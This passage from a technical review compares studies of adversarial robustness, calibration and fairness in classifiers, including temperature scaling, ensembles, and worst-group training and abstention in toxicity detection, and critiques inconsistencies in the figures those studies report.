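The two papers also mean different things by overconfidence. Grabinski and colleagues define it as the average confidence of wrong predictions. Suppose one network gives every image 96% confidence and is right 96% of the time, while another gives every image 85% confidence and is right 80% of the time. By this definition the first network is more overconfident, because its wrong predictions have 96% confidence and the second's have 85%. Yet the first is perfectly calibrated, while the second's confidence exceeds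 its accuracy by 5 points.

Grabinski and colleagues report an average ECE on CIFAR-10 of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. But most of the ordinary networks were about 95% accurate, and since confidence can't exceed 100%, an overconfident network with that accuracy can have a standard ECE of at most about 0.05. The reported figures must measure something else, perhaps a difference that ignores how rare errors are. Grabinski and colleagues also say that robust models are not always better calibrated on unaltered images.

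Some of the comparisons were also uneven, because many leaderboard models were trained on extra images and their ordinary counterparts were not. For one architecture, the robust model was 91.1% accurate on unaltered images and its counterpart 87.9%, so the extra data may explain part of the difference in confidence.

Forms of adversarial training also differ in how they affect confidence. *RobustBench* found that most models that resisted attacks on every pixel were underconfident. Models that resisted attacks of limited Euclidean length were sometimes better calibrated than ordinary networks, but this advantage disappeared after temperature scaling. The PGD network of Chiron and colleagues was overconfident by 7.6 points. Its longer training may have contributed, since they trained it for 200 epochs, twice as many as the ordinary network. Béthune and colleagues showed that higher confidence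 keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss after a network has fitted its training images. Chiron and colleagues don't report a shorter run that would test this explanation.

Most of the disagreement would probably disappear if researchers applied temperature scaling before comparing networks. The PGD network's signed error of 7.63 points nearly equals its ECE of 7.67, so almost all of its miscalibration is in one direction. A single temperature corrects that kind of error well. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the difference in ECE between ordinary models and models that resist attacks on every pixel, but did not remove it. The remaining difference is better evidence of a conflict between robustness and calibration than the raw figures.

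Adversarial training makes a model's confidence a much better guide to whether its predictions are correct when it is under attack. Grabinski and colleagues measured how often a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one (the AUC). On unaltered images, an ordinary network scored 0.90 and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored 0.85. Under the PGD attack, the adversarially trained network scored 0.96 and the ordinary network scored 0.09, so the ordinary network's wrong predictions nearly always had higher confidence than its correct ones.

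### How miscalibration can imitate robustness

Confidence can also distort measurements of robustness. Many attacks search for small changes that lower the probability of the correct label. If a network's probabilities are all extremely close to 0 or 1, small changes to the input hardly affect them, so the attack has no direction to follow. The network then appears robust even if a small change would make it misclassify the input.

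*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) fitted a temperature to models' logits to test whether extreme miscalibration makes them look more robust than they are. Ordinary temperature scaling significantly reduced the measured robustness of overconfident models. Scaling doesn't change any predicted label, so the models can't have become easier to fool. The earlier attacks must have missed perturbations that worked. Scaling was less effective on extremely underconfident models. The paper warns that some adversarial training methods may produce this illusion of robustness, either by design or through an implementation detail.

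An experiment that reports worse calibration and better robustness may therefore have measured one effect twice. To rule this out, researchers can repeat the attack after temperature scaling or use a Lipschitz certificate, which rescaling doesn't affect.

### Fair pre-processing and ensembles

*Fair, Robust, and Calibrated Deep Learning with Heavy-Tailed Subgroups* (Hampton, 2023), an MIT master's thesis, is an early attempt to study all three properties together. It examines imbalanced data in which marginalized groups are underrepresented. In the first study, Hampton found that fair pre-processing, which alters the training data to make the resulting model fairer, involves a trade-off among fairness, robustness and calibration, and proposed an adaptive sampling algorithm to overcome it. The second study concluded that ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, improve all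 three properties without any further intervention.

Other work only partly supports the claim about ensembles. In *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* (2022), ensembles alone slightly worsened disparate impact, the ratio of groups' rates of favourable decisions, but made it less variable. Methods designed to reduce bias almost always improved the ratio, with or without an ensemble.

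*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that ensembles of neural networks help some groups more than others, and that differences in how much the members disagree can explain this. By a standard identity, the squared error of the models' average score is lower than their average squared error by the variance of their scores. For example, if two models give scores of 0.9 and 0.5 to a borrower who repays, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average score is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two scores. If the models always agree about one group, averaging them does nothing for that group.

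The same paper found ensembles better calibrated than single networks. The better calibration made it easier to equalize error rates afterwards with the method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts the decisions for each group. Ensembles may therefore help with fairness indirectly.

### Training for the worst-off group

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) gives detailed figures on how training for fairness affects calibration in classifiers that detect toxic online comments. Such classifiers often learn to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity, because hateful comments frequently mention minorities. "Robust" here refers to performance in the worst-off group, and the experiment involved no attacker.

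Surana trained a small language model on 160,000 comments in three ways. Standard training minimized the average loss. Reweighting gave more weight to rare combinations of identity and label. Worst-group training used GDRO, the minimax method from the SPECTRE comparison, which keeps increasing the weight of the groups with the highest losses. The test set contained 20,000 comments, including 18,217 that mentioned no identity, which Surana calls the background.

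The first AUC in the table covers all comments. The second measures how often a toxic background comment scores higher than a harmless comment that mentions white people. The third measures how often a toxic comment that mentions white people scores higher than a harmless background comment.

| Measure | Standard | Reweighted | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
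| AUC, toxic background and harmless "white" | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| AUC, toxic "white" and harmless background | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| ECE, all comments | 1.3% | 4.2% | 13.4% |
| ECE, background | 1.0% | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| ECE, comments mentioning white people | 8.7% | 25.7% | 13.5% |
| ECE, comments mentioning black people | 9.5% | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| ECE, comments mentioning Jewish people | 14.4% | 18.5% | 12.9% |
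| ECE, comments mentioning women | 3.9% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Harmless "white" comments with scores above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Both interventions made harmless comments that mention an identity less likely to score higher than toxic background comments, for all eight identity groups that Surana tested. But toxic comments about those groups became harder to distinguish from harmless background comments, in every group with enough examples to measure this. Reweighting also tripled the calibration gap between comments about white people and the background, from 7.7 to 23.2 points. A moderator who removes every comment that scores above 0.99 would remove no harmless comments about white people under standard training, but almost 4% of them after reweighting.

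Worst-group training closed the calibration gaps mainly by making calibration worse on the background. Its ECE was higher than standard training's in seven of the eight identity groups, all except comments that mention Jewish people. Calibration errors can therefore be equal across groups even when calibration has become worse for nearly everyone, so a fairness criterion should limit the error in each group as well as the difference between groups.

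Small samples inflate the ECE, so the evidence that standard training treats groups unequally is less certain than it looks. In a bin of ten predictions that each have a 70% chance of being right, the observed accuracy differs from 70% by 11 points on average, even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Only 83 test comments mentioned Jewish people, and these were spread over up to 15 bins. Surana reports confidence intervals that exclude a gap of zero, but they come from resampling the same comments, which adds more noise of this kind. The gaps after reweighting are too large for noise to explain easily.

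The figures for worst-group training are also inconsistent. An overall ECE can't exceed the average ECE of the parts, weighted by their size. The background makes up 91% of the comments and has an ECE of 11.8%, so an overall ECE of 13.4% would require an ECE of about 30% for the rest, but the highest figure for any identity group is 14.5%. Either way, calibration was roughly ten times worse than with standard training, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

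### What abstention adds

Surana also tested abstention, in which a model leaves its least confident predictions to a human. With standard training, setting aside 30% of the comments reduced the error rate from 5.35% to 0.75% on the rest. The benefit was smaller for comments that mention white people. Abstention only narrowed the gap between their error rate and the background's from 19.9 to 11.4 points, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes.

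With worst-group training, abstention raised the error rate on the remaining comments. Surana concludes that this kind of training breaks the link between confidence and correctness. The method also raised most harmless comments' scores, which could be a simpler explanation. This shift makes the model appear less certain about harmless comments it classifies correctly, because their scores move closer to 0.5, and more certain about those it wrongly flags, because their scores move closer to 1. With an overall AUC of 0.928, the model still ranked comments well.

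Temperature scaling can't correct such a shift, because it only stretches or shrinks the logits around zero. Surana found that the best temperature was 1.0 for all three models, which left their calibration unchanged. Shifting every logit by a constant fitted on held-out data could reverse a uniform shift and might restore much of the benefit of abstention, but Surana did not try this.

The method also needed better tuning. Even after Surana slowed how fast the group weights change, 83% of the weight stayed on background comments, which the method was not meant to help. Surana expects sampling more comments from rare groups to stabilize the weights. These results are so far weak evidence that worst-group training must harm calibration.

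### Inherent conflicts and avoidable ones

The impossibility theorems show that no change in training can reconcile group calibration with demographic parity when base rates differ. A developer also can't make all classes equally robust without giving up some of the robustness available to distinctive ones, such as cars. Suppose an image of a cat and an image of a dog are a distance of 1 apart, and a classifier labels both correctly. Their certified radii can't add up to more than 1, because the predicted label has to change somewhere between them. Classes that look alike therefore have less room for large radii than distinctive ones, whatever the training method.

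The other conflicts depend much more on the method. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt) compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular datasets. Decision-tree models performed well in the worst-off subgroups, even compared with methods designed for fairness or robustness. The specialized models often did well on one measure and badly on another, and the trees were less sensitive to tuning. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) found that plain XGBoost often did at least as well on every measure as neural networks with fairness interventions. If switching to another kind of model improves both fairness and accuracy, the trade-off measured within the first kind isn't a limit of the task itself. Neither comparison shows how the trees perform against an attacker.

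The loss of calibration after adversarial training or reweighting also looks largely avoidable, because it varies with the training method and developers can often correct it afterwards with temperature scaling or multicalibration. However, multicalibration can invalidate a robustness certificate.

### Which studies measured all three properties

| Study | Robustness | Calibration | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
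| Hampton | Yes | Yes | Yes, with underrepresented subgroups |
| Surana | Ranking on another dataset, standard training only | ECE, overall and by identity group | Ranking and error gaps between identity groups |
| Rivas and Frank | Accuracy under attack | No | Parity and error-rate gaps between men and women |
| Chiron and colleagues | Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy | ECE, overall | No |
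| Grabinski and colleagues | Accuracy under attack | Confidence in errors, and a form of ECE | No |
| *GF-Score* | Score based on confidence | No | Differences between label classes |
| Jin and colleagues | Accuracy under attack | No | Accuracy in the worst label class |
| Elzayn and Goldin | No | Differences between groups at the same score | Differences between groups for the same outcome |

Only Hampton and Surana measure all three properties, and Surana tests robustness only to distribution shift. When Surana applied the standard model to social media posts from another dataset, its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, barely better than chance. Apart from Hampton, none of these studies measured both resistance to attack and calibration within groups of people. Rivas and Frank could fill much of this gap without training new models. Their existing models already produce scores for men and women,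 which could be checked against the true incomes in the test data, with and without an attack.
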